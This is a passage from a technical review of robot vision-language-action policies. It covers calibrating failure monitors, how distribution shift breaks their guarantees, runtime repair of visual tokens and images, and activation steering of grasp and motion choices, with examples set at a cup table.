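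Calibration also treats everything in a successful episode as normal, including the breaches of safety limits that Fan and colleagues found. If the monitor is meant to respond to hard contacts, the developer should remove episodes containing them from the calibration data. Otherwise, the threshold may be higher than the scores that hard contacts produce.

### Why a change in conditions breaks the limit

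The ranking argument requires the calibration episodes and the next episode to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Steps within an episode generally aren't exchangeable, because each movement affects the next. Whole episodes can be exchangeable, as Ward and colleagues note, but hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings can make later episodes differ from the calibration set.

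Suppose the highest scores of good episodes at the cup table follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 11.6 then gives false alarms in 5% of good episodes. If a warmer lamp raises every score by 2 without affecting the grasp, the same threshold gives false alarms in 64% of them.

Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms. Suppose the highest scores of failed episodes average 14, with the same spread, so the monitor detects 99% of them. In a new kitchen, feature collapse of the kind that Kang and colleagues described might lower that average to 10, the same as for good episodes. The monitor would then detect only 5% of failures, but its false-alarm rate would still be 5%, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the monitor still works. If the policy relies on the same collapsed features, this is a common-cause failure,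 in which the same fault affects both the policy and the monitor meant to catch its failures.

New tasks also break exchangeability. On tasks absent from the calibration data, Podolinsky and colleagues found that ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs. Among runs where Learn-then-Test returned a threshold, 40% to 86% met the false-alarm target and 57% to 90% met the detection target. Each figure comes from at most 14 runs, so only the large gap between the methods is informative.

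Huang and colleagues found that median scores were 2% to 8% lower for the policy's successful episodes than for human demonstrations. A threshold set on demonstrations could therefore be too high for the policy and miss more failures.

### Early warnings from OpenVLA's activations

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain signs of an approaching failure. They ran a fine-tuned version on five of LIBERO's long tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

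At each step, Mahato and Ren recorded one vector of activations from layer 8, 10 or 16 of the 32-layer language backbone. They took it from the last pass that produces an action token, so the result is about a late mixture of scene and movement information, not the vision encoder. On the episodes with covered images, they trained a logistic probe (a linear probe that outputs a probability) to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. They tested how well it ranked the last 15 steps of failed episodes above the earlier steps.

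The layer-16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.952 at layer 8 and 0.801 at layer 10. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under slight changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than chance. When Mahato and Ren applied the layer-16 probe to episodes with a jittering camera, without retraining it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They could not test the probe on episodes with shifted colours because all 100 succeeded, which is odd, since 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images failed.

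The 0.972 figure probably overstates how well the probe would predict new failures. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on separate runs with the same tasks, starting states and random seed. An arm that starts from the same state and receives the same covered image tends to repeat its movements, so the test run can nearly duplicate the training run. The probe could score well by recognising a moment from a familiar episode. The camera-jitter test reused the same starting states, so it doesn't rule this out. The failure times are also uncertain, because they came from automatic rules that nobody checked, such as too little progress towards the target over 25 steps.

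Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from clean episodes, in which the images were unaltered. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and another could not begin for five steps after that. The layer-16 probe raised 3.32 warnings per clean episode, although a warning was active in only 2.63% of steps. At three steps per warning, episodes must have averaged about 380 steps, so even this small share of steps meant several interruptions per episode.

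Some of the warnings may have been justified, because many clean episodes fail. But Mahato and Ren counted the warnings in the same episodes they used to set the threshold, so new episodes could produce more. A threshold based on each successful episode's highest score would prevent most false warnings, but it would also be higher, and their results don't show how many failures it would still detect.

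### Calibrating on altered episodes

A developer can try to prepare the monitor for changes in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from SAFE, the probe trained on successful and failed episodes. They tried adding episodes with distracting objects or reworded instructions to the probe's training data, to its calibration data, and to both. For OpenVLA in simulation, they added 256 episodes to the original 450 for training, and 117 to the original 50 for calibration.

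In simulation, they tested the monitors on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus episodes for each policy. They also ran tests on a real Franka arm, with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new starting poses. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 is high only when the monitor detects most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For comparison, the second column shows the score of a monitor that raises an alarm in every episode.

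| Policy and setting | Alarm every time | SAFE | Altered episodes in training | In calibration | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Using altered episodes for both purposes improved on SAFE in all four settings. A separate measure of how well the scores rank failures above successes also rose in all four, with statistical significance in three. But on the real arm with π0, the trivial monitor scored higher than every version of the probe. The average also includes many false-alarm rates that no user would accept. At α = 0.05, using altered episodes for both raised F1 from 0.85 to 0.91 for π0 in simulation, but only from 0.15 to 0.24 on the real arm.

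LIBERO-Plus also changes the camera and the lighting, which the added episodes did not, so some of the benefit may extend to changes the monitor was not built for, but the scores are pooled, so we can't tell which ones. Simulating more kinds of change doesn't necessarily make a monitor more robust. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting and table texture to the training and calibration data, the monitor generally did worse than with distracting objects and rewordings alone, although the ranking measure improved for π0. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so each kind of episode received less training, which may explain part of the result.

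Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary changes. Even if the robot later meets the same mix of conditions as in calibration, the limit on false alarms applies only to the mix as a whole. If half of the episodes have glare, an overall rate of 5% could mean no false alarms in ordinary light and 10% under glare. The developer could set a separate threshold for each condition, but would need a reliable way to tell which condition applies and at least 19 successful episodes in each to guarantee a rate of at most 5%. For π0 on the real arm, the unaltered calibration data contained only 14 successes, so the lowest limit the developer could guarantee was 6.7%.

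### Recalibration and moving thresholds

After a lasting change, such as the new lamp, the developer can collect new successful episodes and repeat the procedure. The calculation is fast, taking less than 2 milliseconds with Podolinsky and colleagues' method, but collecting the episodes takes longer. If moving the cup takes ten seconds, 19 successes take just over three minutes, plus the time to reset the table. Collection takes even longer if the change also makes the policy fail more often. At the 17% success rate that Mahato and Ren measured with covered images, 19 successes would take about 112 episodes.

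The monitor has no valid threshold until recalibration is finished, so the robot should run only when nobody is within reach. Someone should also check that the change is harmless before recalibrating, because calibrating on images from a dirty lens would make the dirt count as normal.

Another option is to adjust the threshold θ slightly after each good episode:

θ ← θ + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.5, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.475. In the earlier example, the lamp raised all scores by 2, so the threshold would need five false alarms to catch up. This adds no delay to a single alarm, but someone has to judge whether each alarm was false. If they wrongly dismiss real ones, the threshold rises until the monitor no longer responds to the fault.

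A threshold can also vary within an episode. *Foresight* (2026) uses the form

δₜ = μₜ + q·σₜ,

where μₜ is the mean score of successful episodes at time t, σₜ describes their spread, and the conformal procedure supplies q. This allows higher scores while the gripper closes on the cup than during the easy trip to the tray. It requires the arm to keep its usual pace, however. If glare slows the arm, the monitor may compare the score of a grasp with the threshold for the trip. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a constant threshold for this reason.

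A varying threshold adds no fixed delay, but it can miss failures that a constant one detects. For the best monitor in Huang and colleagues' surgical tests, switching from a constant to a varying threshold reduced the detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5% and false alarms from two in 80 good episodes to none.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule requires several consecutive scores above the threshold before the monitor raises an alarm, so a single noisy frame can't stop the robot. According to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), if scores are nearly independent, requiring K in a row reduces the false-alarm rate per step from α to about α^K, but delays the alarm by at least K − 1 scores. With α at 0.05 and K at 3, the rate falls to about one false alarm per 8,000 steps.

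Consecutive scores are rarely independent, because consecutive images are similar. In Mahato and Ren's study, independent scores would have produced less than one warning per clean episode under the rule of two consecutive steps, but the actual scores produced 3.32. A developer can avoid assuming independence by including the persistence rule in the calibration. For each successful episode, the developer finds the lowest score in every run of K consecutive scores, then keeps the highest of these lows. Applying the conformal procedure to the kept values limits false alarms for the complete rule.

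The delay depends on how often new scores arrive. If the vision encoder runs at 30 frames a second, requiring three scores rather than one adds about 0.07 seconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 3 centimetres. If scores arrive only when the policy runs, every half second, the same rule adds one second, and the arm travels 50 centimetres. OGAM's rule is slower still because it requires three abnormal seconds.

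The best K depends on how long the noise lasts. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks simulated episodes for safety violations, uses K = 5 to decide when an object has become stable, because noise in its recordings lasted one or two frames and genuine stability lasted at least seven. At 50 milliseconds a frame, this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds. In failure scores, noise and real failures may not differ so clearly in duration.

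A short persistence rule need not make the alarm late if the signal is good. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor from features of the policy's activations that they could match to concepts such as "bowl grasped". It raises an alarm after three consecutive scores above a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On new simulated episodes of π0.5, it detected 99% of failures, a median of 10 steps after they began, with 3% false alarms. A monitor on the full activations took 25 steps and had twice as many false alarms.

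Ahmed and colleagues also tried a simple time-out, which raises an alarm when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. This alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their monitor. On a real robot arm, the best version of the monitor detected 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove. Its single false alarm made the false-alarm rate 13%.

A drop in the monitor's score should not be enough to cancel an alarm. When the robot in Ward and colleagues' study dropped a cable, the score rose sharply, then returned to normal once the cable was out of the camera's view. If the alarm had ended when the score fell, the robot could have carried on with the cable still on the floor.

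## Correcting the visual representation during operation

If an alarm indicates a problem with the camera, a safety layer could try to repair the visual representation so the robot can keep working. A very small change to the visual tokens can make a policy work from a new camera position, but researchers have so far learned that change in advance, from a new demonstration. Methods that update the network during an episode have achieved smaller gains, and one that adjusts the vision encoder has achieved almost none. Repairing the camera image before it reaches the encoder has sometimes worked better, but the largest gains depended on knowing the kind of fault or the camera's new position in advance.

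### Rescaling the visual tokens

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted π0.5 to new camera positions in LIBERO. Their simplest method, Feature Token Modulation (FTM), leaves the policy's weights alone and changes the visual tokens just before they enter the language backbone:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

F contains the visual tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. γ scales each of the 2,048 features and β shifts it. Every token gets the same γ and β, so there are 4,096 values to learn.

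Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA) works inside the vision encoder, replacing a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA. The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this small number is the rank of the correction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have only 32,000 in total.

Li and colleagues trained both corrections to reproduce the movements in a single human demonstration of each task. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last row shows LoRA, a conventional fine-tuning method that makes low-rank changes throughout the policy.

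| Correction | Values to learn | New viewpoints | Lighting | Background texture | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| FTM | about 4,000 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| LoRA | 467 million | 90.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

Nearly all of the benefit occurred when the viewpoint changed. π0.5 already handled the other changes well, so these results give little evidence that FTM could correct for glare or blur. The long tasks remained difficult from new viewpoints, where FTM succeeded 70.0% of the time and FLA 77.5%.

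FTM works surprisingly well for a moved camera. It applies the same correction to every token, so it can't move the blue cup from one patch of the image to another or undo the geometry of the new view. The later layers must still relate the cup's new image position to the right movement. π0.5 may have learned to do this from its varied training data, and the wrist camera helps by showing the gap between the gripper and the cup.

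Li and colleagues conclude that viewpoint failures arise mainly in the encoder and that the rest of the policy remains competent. Their results support a weaker claim, that changing the encoder's output is enough to fix most of these failures. They trained the corrections on the robot's movements, so a change in the encoder could have compensated for a weakness later in the policy. In a two-dimensional plot of the tokens, FLA moved the new view's tokens next to the original view's, but the two groups still did not overlap. The features therefore don't have to match the originals for the policy to work, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that making features agree across views gave no reliable gain.

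They also applied FLA to a real Franka arm, using one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint and 750 training steps. They describe consistent success on five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door, but give no success rates.

### The theoretical argument for small corrections

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why such small corrections can be enough. It rests on three assumptions:

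1. A small change in the tokens causes only a small change in the policy's actions. For any two nearby sets of tokens z and z′, the action distributions differ by at most L·‖z − z′‖, where L is a constant. The difference is measured as total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions.
2. The best actions are the same before and after the visual change.
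3. A rescaling and shift, or a low-rank change, can bring the new tokens close to the old ones.

Let z* be the average token over the training images. If the corrected tokens have a root-mean-square distance of at most ε from z*, the resulting action distributions differ on average by at most Lε from the policy's action distribution for z*. For FLA, the squared error of the best rank-r correction is the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out, by the Eckart–Young theorem. A low rank is therefore enough if the ideal correction has only a few large singular values.

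The proof for FTM is valid, but z* is a poor target. If γ is −1 for every feature and β equals z*, the corrected tokens are z* for every image. Both ε and the bound Lε are then zero, but the policy receives no visual information. A useful guarantee would compare the corrected tokens with those that the original camera would have produced for the same scene. If the two are always within ε of each other, the first assumption again limits the difference in actions to Lε.

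Even this version would need a measured value of L, which the argument does not provide. Small differences can also add up over an episode. If the action distribution can differ by up to 1% each time the policy runs, the distribution of whole episodes with 20 runs can differ by up to 20%.

The second assumption holds if someone bumps the camera mount, because the cup has not moved. It fails if a person also reaches across the table at that moment, because the best action changes.

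### From advance adaptation to a runtime response

FTM and FLA adapt the policy before use. If a bump moved the camera at the cup table, the robot would have to wait while someone guided the arm through the task by hand and then trained the correction. A developer could prepare corrections for a few expected camera positions and switch between them during operation, but the safety layer would have to recognise which one applied.

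A correction that helps with a faulty image can do damage when the image is clean. Suppose a feature normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a camera fault changes both to 2. Setting γ to −0.5 and β to −1 halves the feature and subtracts 1, which restores the normal mean (0.5 · 2 − 1 = 0) and standard deviation (0.5 · 2 = 1). If a false alarm applies the same correction to a clean image, it shifts the feature's distribution to a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

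Instead of using stored corrections, the layer could calculate γ and β from recent images, choosing the values that restore each feature's normal mean and spread. This needs no demonstration, but it treats every unusual value as an error. If a feature responds to hands and the training recordings contained few people, its value will rise when someone reaches over the table. Restoring the normal mean would then weaken the signal the policy needs in order to avoid the person.

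### Adjusting the network within an episode

In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested ActMAD on SmolVLA, a small VLA policy. ActMAD, which other researchers developed for ordinary vision models, adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the means and variances of its activations closer to those from clean images. Lee and colleagues collected these statistics from 1,888 clean frames. Each time the policy ran, ActMAD took one training step using the eight most recent frames.

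Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories (SALT) takes its target from the part of an action chunk that the robot has not yet executed. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and executes 8 before predicting again, so the old chunk overlaps with the new one for 42 actions. If fog covers the lens between the two predictions, the old actions still reflect a clear view.

A gate decides when SALT starts. For each visual token, it measures the change since the previous run as

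dᵢ = 1 − cosine similarity of the old and new token.

It compares each dᵢ with that token's normal changes, averages the results and starts SALT if the average is above a threshold. SALT then trains the policy for five steps to reproduce the old plan from the new image, and the policy generates its chunk again. The updates change only 2,560 scale values in SmolVLA's action expert, each by at most about 16%. They stay in place for the rest of the episode, and the next leftover becomes the next target. SALT detects the problem in the visual tokens but corrects it in a later part of the network.

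The table gives average success rates in per cent on ten long LIBERO tasks, with four kinds of blur and one of fog. The fault began partway through the episode and affected both cameras. Each average over the five faults comes from 1,000 episodes, and each clean result from 200.

| Method | What it changes | SmolVLA, clean | SmolVLA, faults | GR00T N1.7, clean | GR00T N1.7, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
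| None | Nothing | 71.5 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| ActMAD | Vision encoder | 74.5 | 44.5 | 82.0 | 60.4 |
| SALT | Action expert | 70.5 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 66.0 |

ActMAD's gain on SmolVLA is six episodes in 1,000, so it may be chance. This is the only direct test here of changing the vision encoder during an episode, and it covers one method, tested by the developers of a rival, which isn't enough to tell whether the idea works. But the test does show a risk, because ActMAD made GR00T fail every clean episode at the step size that Lee and colleagues used for SmolVLA. They had to make the steps a hundred times smaller.

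SALT did better because the old plan contains information from before the fault. Under Gaussian blur, one update brought SmolVLA's plan closer to the one it would have made from a clean image, reducing the median distance from 1.79 to 1.17. When Lee and colleagues replaced the target with a plan from another episode of the same task, the success rate was no better than without adaptation. When the fault was present from the first frame, there was no clean plan to learn from, and the success rate was almost the same with SALT (32.9%) as without it (32.5%).

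SALT was also tested on a real arm with three tasks, under blur, fog, darkness and a mesh over the overhead camera. It raised the number of fully completed trials from 21 to 47 out of 240, but most trials still failed. Even with normal images, the unadapted policy completed only half of its trials.

SALT's gate raised false alarms in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clean episodes, but success in clean episodes fell by only one percentage point. A false alarm does much less harm than a fixed correction would, because the old plan usually agrees with the new one in a clean episode. The gate also missed many faults on GR00T, where it started SALT after the fault in only 67.4% of the affected episodes.

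The danger arises when the scene itself changes. If a person suddenly reaches across the table, many visual tokens change at once, which could trigger the gate. SALT would then train the policy towards the plan it made before the hand appeared. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when a moved object has made the old plan invalid, and their tests include no people.

SALT also slows the policy down. On a fast data-centre graphics card, a run of SmolVLA takes 559 milliseconds with an update instead of 135, and the robot waits for the new chunk of actions. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 28 centimetres in 559 milliseconds. The changing weights also make the robot harder to approve, because the policy that finishes the episode differs from the one the developer tested. SALT limits this difference by bounding the changes and resetting them after every episode.

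### Attenuating tokens and blending actions

Instead of restoring damaged features, a policy can rely less on parts of the image that don't seem to matter. *DIVA* builds this into OpenVLA-OFT. A small network compares each visual token with the instruction and gives it a relevance α between 0 and 1. DIVA multiplies the token by α before it enters the backbone. Inside the backbone, it weakens every token with α below 0.3 again at each layer, by the factor

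1 − 0.5(1 − α).

A token with a relevance of 0.2 enters at a fifth of its strength, and each layer then multiplies it by 0.6. The layers do not further weaken tokens at or above the threshold.

DIVA raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 72.6% without training on altered scenes. The largest gain was on camera changes, from 56.4% to 62.4%. But a developer cannot add DIVA to a finished policy, because the policy and the relevance network have to train together for the last 10,000 of 160,000 steps. Stronger attenuation also removed useful context. Lowering the average relevance target from 0.4 to 0.2, with a correspondingly lower threshold, reduced success on the standard tasks from 98.0% to 96.0%, slightly below the policy without DIVA.

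Scoring tokens by relevance to the task is risky near people. The instruction to put the blue cup on the tray doesn't mention the person's hand, so the network could give the hand a low score. DIVA keeps every token partly to maintain obstacle awareness, but a hand with a relevance of 0.05 would enter the backbone at a twentieth of its normal strength.

BAS-VLA, which Liu, You and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, leaves the tokens unchanged and uses them to decide whether to correct the action. One part of the system handles changed instructions. An optional second part handles changes in appearance by making a copy of the image with weaker colour casts, lighting effects and textures, then running the frozen policy on both versions. Its gate multiplies four values between 0 and 1:

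- how early the episode is
- how much the encoder's middle-layer features differ between the two images
- how well its late-layer features agree
- how much the two proposed actions differ.

The idea is that a harmless change in appearance should alter the middle layers but leave the meaning in the late layers intact. If τ is the product of the four values, the robot executes

(1 − ατ) · original action + ατ · action from the cleaned image,

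where α is a small fixed weight. With gate values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, τ is 0.45. If α were 0.2, the second action would have a weight of only 9%, so a mistaken correction could do limited damage.

On one LIBERO task with an altered visual style, this raised success from 42% to 70% over 200 episodes. Success on a matched set of unaltered scenes was only 54%, so the correction may have done something other than restore the policy's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the gate missed 23.5% of harmless appearance changes and activated unnecessarily in 7.5% of clean cases. A complete run took a median of 924 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 46 centimetres. Averaging two conflicting actions can produce an unsafe one, as it can in blended controllers.

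SHIELD, a small Stanford course project, applied corrections in the action expert. The corrections helped against noise in the actions but not against blur or a changed viewpoint, probably because the expert receives the scene only through the backbone. A correction in the expert therefore has no other information about the scene to use. SALT also acts on the expert, but it uses a plan from before the fault.

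### Repairing the image before the encoder

A safety layer can also correct the input image, which stops errors from spreading through the network and works with any policy that takes images. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA, an early method of this kind for scenes with distracting objects and backgrounds. A vision-language model lists everything in the first image that the task doesn't require. A segmentation network locates these items, and BYOVLA blurs each one in turn to measure how much the policy's proposed movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 millimetres, an image-editing model removes the item from the image.

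BYOVLA restored the success rate of Octo, a small policy, in a cluttered toy kitchen to about its uncluttered level of 67%. Painting out every irrelevant object worked less well than painting out only those that affected Octo's movement. Hancock and colleagues suggest that this was because Octo's training data contained cluttered scenes, so an unnaturally empty one was unfamiliar.

BYOVLA's process took about two seconds and was tested only in static scenes. At the cup table, the vision-language model could list the person's hand as irrelevant to moving the cup. If the policy had learned to avoid the hand, the hand would affect the proposed movement, and BYOVLA would then paint the hand out.

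The Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) repairs images damaged by sensor faults. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained it on pairs of clean and damaged frames. It adds only 10 to 50 milliseconds of latency. The table gives success rates in per cent on ten long LIBERO tasks.

| Fault | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
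|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

For π0.5, the recovery from black lines is the largest gain by any correction in this section. But CRT was trained on frames from successful runs of the same ten tasks, with the same five faults, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar fault or table. It also made π0.5 worse under noise, which the policy tolerated fairly well without correction. On clean images, it reduced SmolVLA's success by ten points.

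Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. With CRT, SmolVLA's success rate falls by 10 points on clean images and rises by 14 points when lines cover 20% of the image. If CRT always runs, it improves average success only when more than 42% of episodes have the fault. If a gate turns CRT on in 90% of faulty episodes and 5% of clean ones, that threshold falls to about 4%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose adding such a gate but did not test one.

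Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that judges the quality of each camera image and repairs it when necessary. They used *LIBERO-MAX*, a benchmark that changes the scene or the camera image partway through an episode and compares the result with a run that has the same actions up to that point but no change. On 300 cases with sudden sensor noise, the gate raised the success rate of a policy called X-VLA from 40.7% to 47.7%. The gain is statistically reliable, but while the repair rescued 33 cases, it turned 12 successes into failures.

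The gate had no clear advantage over repairing every image, which reached a 47.3% success rate and did not reduce success in episodes without added noise. A gate matters much more for CRT on SmolVLA, where needless repairs hurt performance, so its value depends on the repair.

Pixel repair can also correct the geometric changes caused by moving a camera, which FTM can't. *CoRe-VLA* (Pan, Wang et al., 2026) uses a depth camera to place every pixel at its position in three-dimensional space, then draws the scene as it would look from the original camera position. A small network sharpens the resulting image. On a real robot arm, with the outside camera moved by 1.6 metres, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.3% to 83.3%.

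The layer needs the camera's exact new position. A developer who deliberately moves the camera can measure this position, but after an accidental bump, the system would first need to estimate it. An error in the position would put the cup in the wrong place in an otherwise convincing image. Some surfaces visible from the original position may also be hidden from the new one, which leaves holes in the reconstruction.

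A person can look at a repaired image and notice that a cup is missing. Corrections to the tokens are usually smaller and can be learned directly from the robot's movements, but nobody can tell from 2,048 shifted features whether the hand is still represented.

### Information that the image lacks

None of these methods can recover information that a fault has removed. If a sleeve covers the lens, the image is equally black whether or not a hand is on the table, so the tokens are identical in both cases. Any correction that uses only those tokens gives the same output in both, and the policy can't respond to the hand.

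Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If S is the scene, X the image, Z the tokens and T(Z) the corrected tokens, then

I(S; T(Z)) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can make information easier for the policy to use, which is why FTM can help with a moved camera, but it can't add information about the current scene.

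CRT raised π0.5's success from 65% to 89% with a black square over the centre of the image. Its network had learned what usually appears there in the same ten tasks, so it could fill the gap with a good guess, and the policy still had the rest of the image. Such guesses are least reliable for rare events. If a person's hand is behind the square 5% of the time, a network that always fills in an empty table is right 95% of the time but hides the hand whenever it is there.

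When Suh and colleagues replaced the tokens from a camera whose image was black with averages, π0.5 completed more tasks but also disturbed more objects. A repaired representation should therefore record which parts are guesses. Otherwise, later components will treat a guess that the table is empty the same way as an observation that it is.

Memory can supply information missing from the current image if it dates from before the fault and the scene has not changed since. A cup on the table is probably still there two seconds later, but a hand moving at half a metre per second could be up to a metre from its last recorded position. A safety layer could therefore use memory to finish a grasp in an empty workspace, but not to conclude that the workspace is still empty.

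A second camera can provide current information if it covers the relevant area. Without SALT, SmolVLA succeeded in 43.9% of episodes when Lee and colleagues applied the faults to both cameras, and in 54.0% when they applied them only to the scene camera. SALT raised the success rate with only the scene camera affected to 60.4%.

The second view also has to contain the right kind of information. In the camera tests by Pan and colleagues, although the wrist camera stayed in its normal place, 76.7% of the trials at the largest displacement ended with a movement that worked locally but was wrong for the task as a whole. In one case, the arm picked up a tape measure before opening the lid of the basket that the tape measure was meant for. The wrist camera showed the tape measure clearly but not the closed lid. At the cup table, a wrist camera could likewise show the cup clearly but miss a hand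 approaching from the side.

A second camera protects against faults in the first only if the two fail independently. If each loses sight of the hand 5% of the time, independently of the other, both lose it 0.25% of the time. But if low sun blinds both at once 2% of the time, both lose sight of the hand at least 2% of the time, however well each works otherwise. A depth sensor or light curtain that doesn't depend on the same light would reduce this common-cause failure more than another ordinary camera beside the first.

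## Steering motion and goals in the later layers

A policy can have an accurate visual representation of the cup table and still take the wrong cup, or pick up a cup of hot coffee by the rim. Repairing the representation wouldn't help in these cases. In most research on steering VLA policies, the intervention comes after the vision encoder, in the language backbone or the action expert, and is meant to change how high the robot lifts, how it grasps, which object it takes or which task it carries out. Steering has worked best so far on choices that the policy already makes both ways, such as grasping a mug by the handle in some episodes and by the rim in others.

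### Directions for speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for parts of the backbone that correspond to words such as "slow" and "up". Each backbone layer contains a feed-forward network whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ.

Here x is the input to the network, wᵢ is one of the fixed vectors, called value vectors, and fᵢ(x) is its weight for that input. The value vectors have the same format as the backbone's final output, so each can be converted into a ranking of words. If "slow" and similar words rank highly, the vector may be related to slow movement. Häon and colleagues chose groups of these vectors and replaced their weights with a constant while the policy ran.

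In simulation, OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% further on average with a group of "fast" vectors than with a group of "slow" ones. "Up" vectors had almost no effect in the early layers and a much larger effect in the late layers.

Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces action tokens, on a real UR5 arm. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no steering. The speed test is weaker evidence than the height test because the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have commanded. It doesn't show how the policy would behave once slower movement had changed the next camera image.

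The words attached to a vector are only a guess about its effect. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from recorded behaviour instead of words. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to estimate a feature of the robot's behaviour from the activations at one layer:

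estimate = W·x + b.

Here x is the average activation over all tokens, W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The feature could be the height of a lift or a score that separates handle grasps from rim grasps.

A second component, the controller, changes the activations only when the estimate falls outside a permitted range. Adding a shift u to x changes the estimate by W·u, so the shift has to satisfy

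W·u = bound − estimate.

Many shifts do this. Any part of u at right angles to W makes the shift larger without affecting the estimate, so the smallest one is a multiple of W. Writing u = c·W gives c·‖W‖² = bound − estimate, and therefore

u = (bound − estimate)·W / ‖W‖².

Suppose there are only two activations and W is (3, 4), so ‖W‖² is 25. The probe estimates a lift of 0.30 metres, and the upper bound is 0.10. The shift is −0.20·(3, 4)/25, or (−0.024, −0.032). It changes the estimate by 3·(−0.024) + 4·(−0.032) = −0.20, which lowers it to the bound. If the estimate had been 0.08, the controller would have left the activations unchanged.

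The controller adds u to every token because this is the smallest total change that moves the average by u. At the cup table, it would change the tokens that show the person's hand as much as those that show the cup.

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the method on π0.5. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot made the preferred choice. The wine bottle results come from 100 simulated episodes per method, and the others from 50 episodes on a real arm.

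| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Probe and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The controller added only about 1% to the computing time. With it, the robot chose the safe object in all 50 trials of both object tests, though the true failure rate could still be several per cent with so few trials. The tests ended when the robot handled the chosen object, so they don't show whether it would have finished the blender or oven task.

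Steering the grasp was less reliable. The robot still put a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of the mug trials. The value vectors made the wine bottle grasp much worse, which shows that relying on the words associated with a vector is risky.

The probes were trained on the same unsteered episodes that supplied the baseline, so the mug probe's 50 examples included only about seven handle grasps. It is encouraging that so few were enough, but the results don't show whether a probe would still work in another kitchen. Developers also couldn't use this method to train a probe for a choice the policy never makes.

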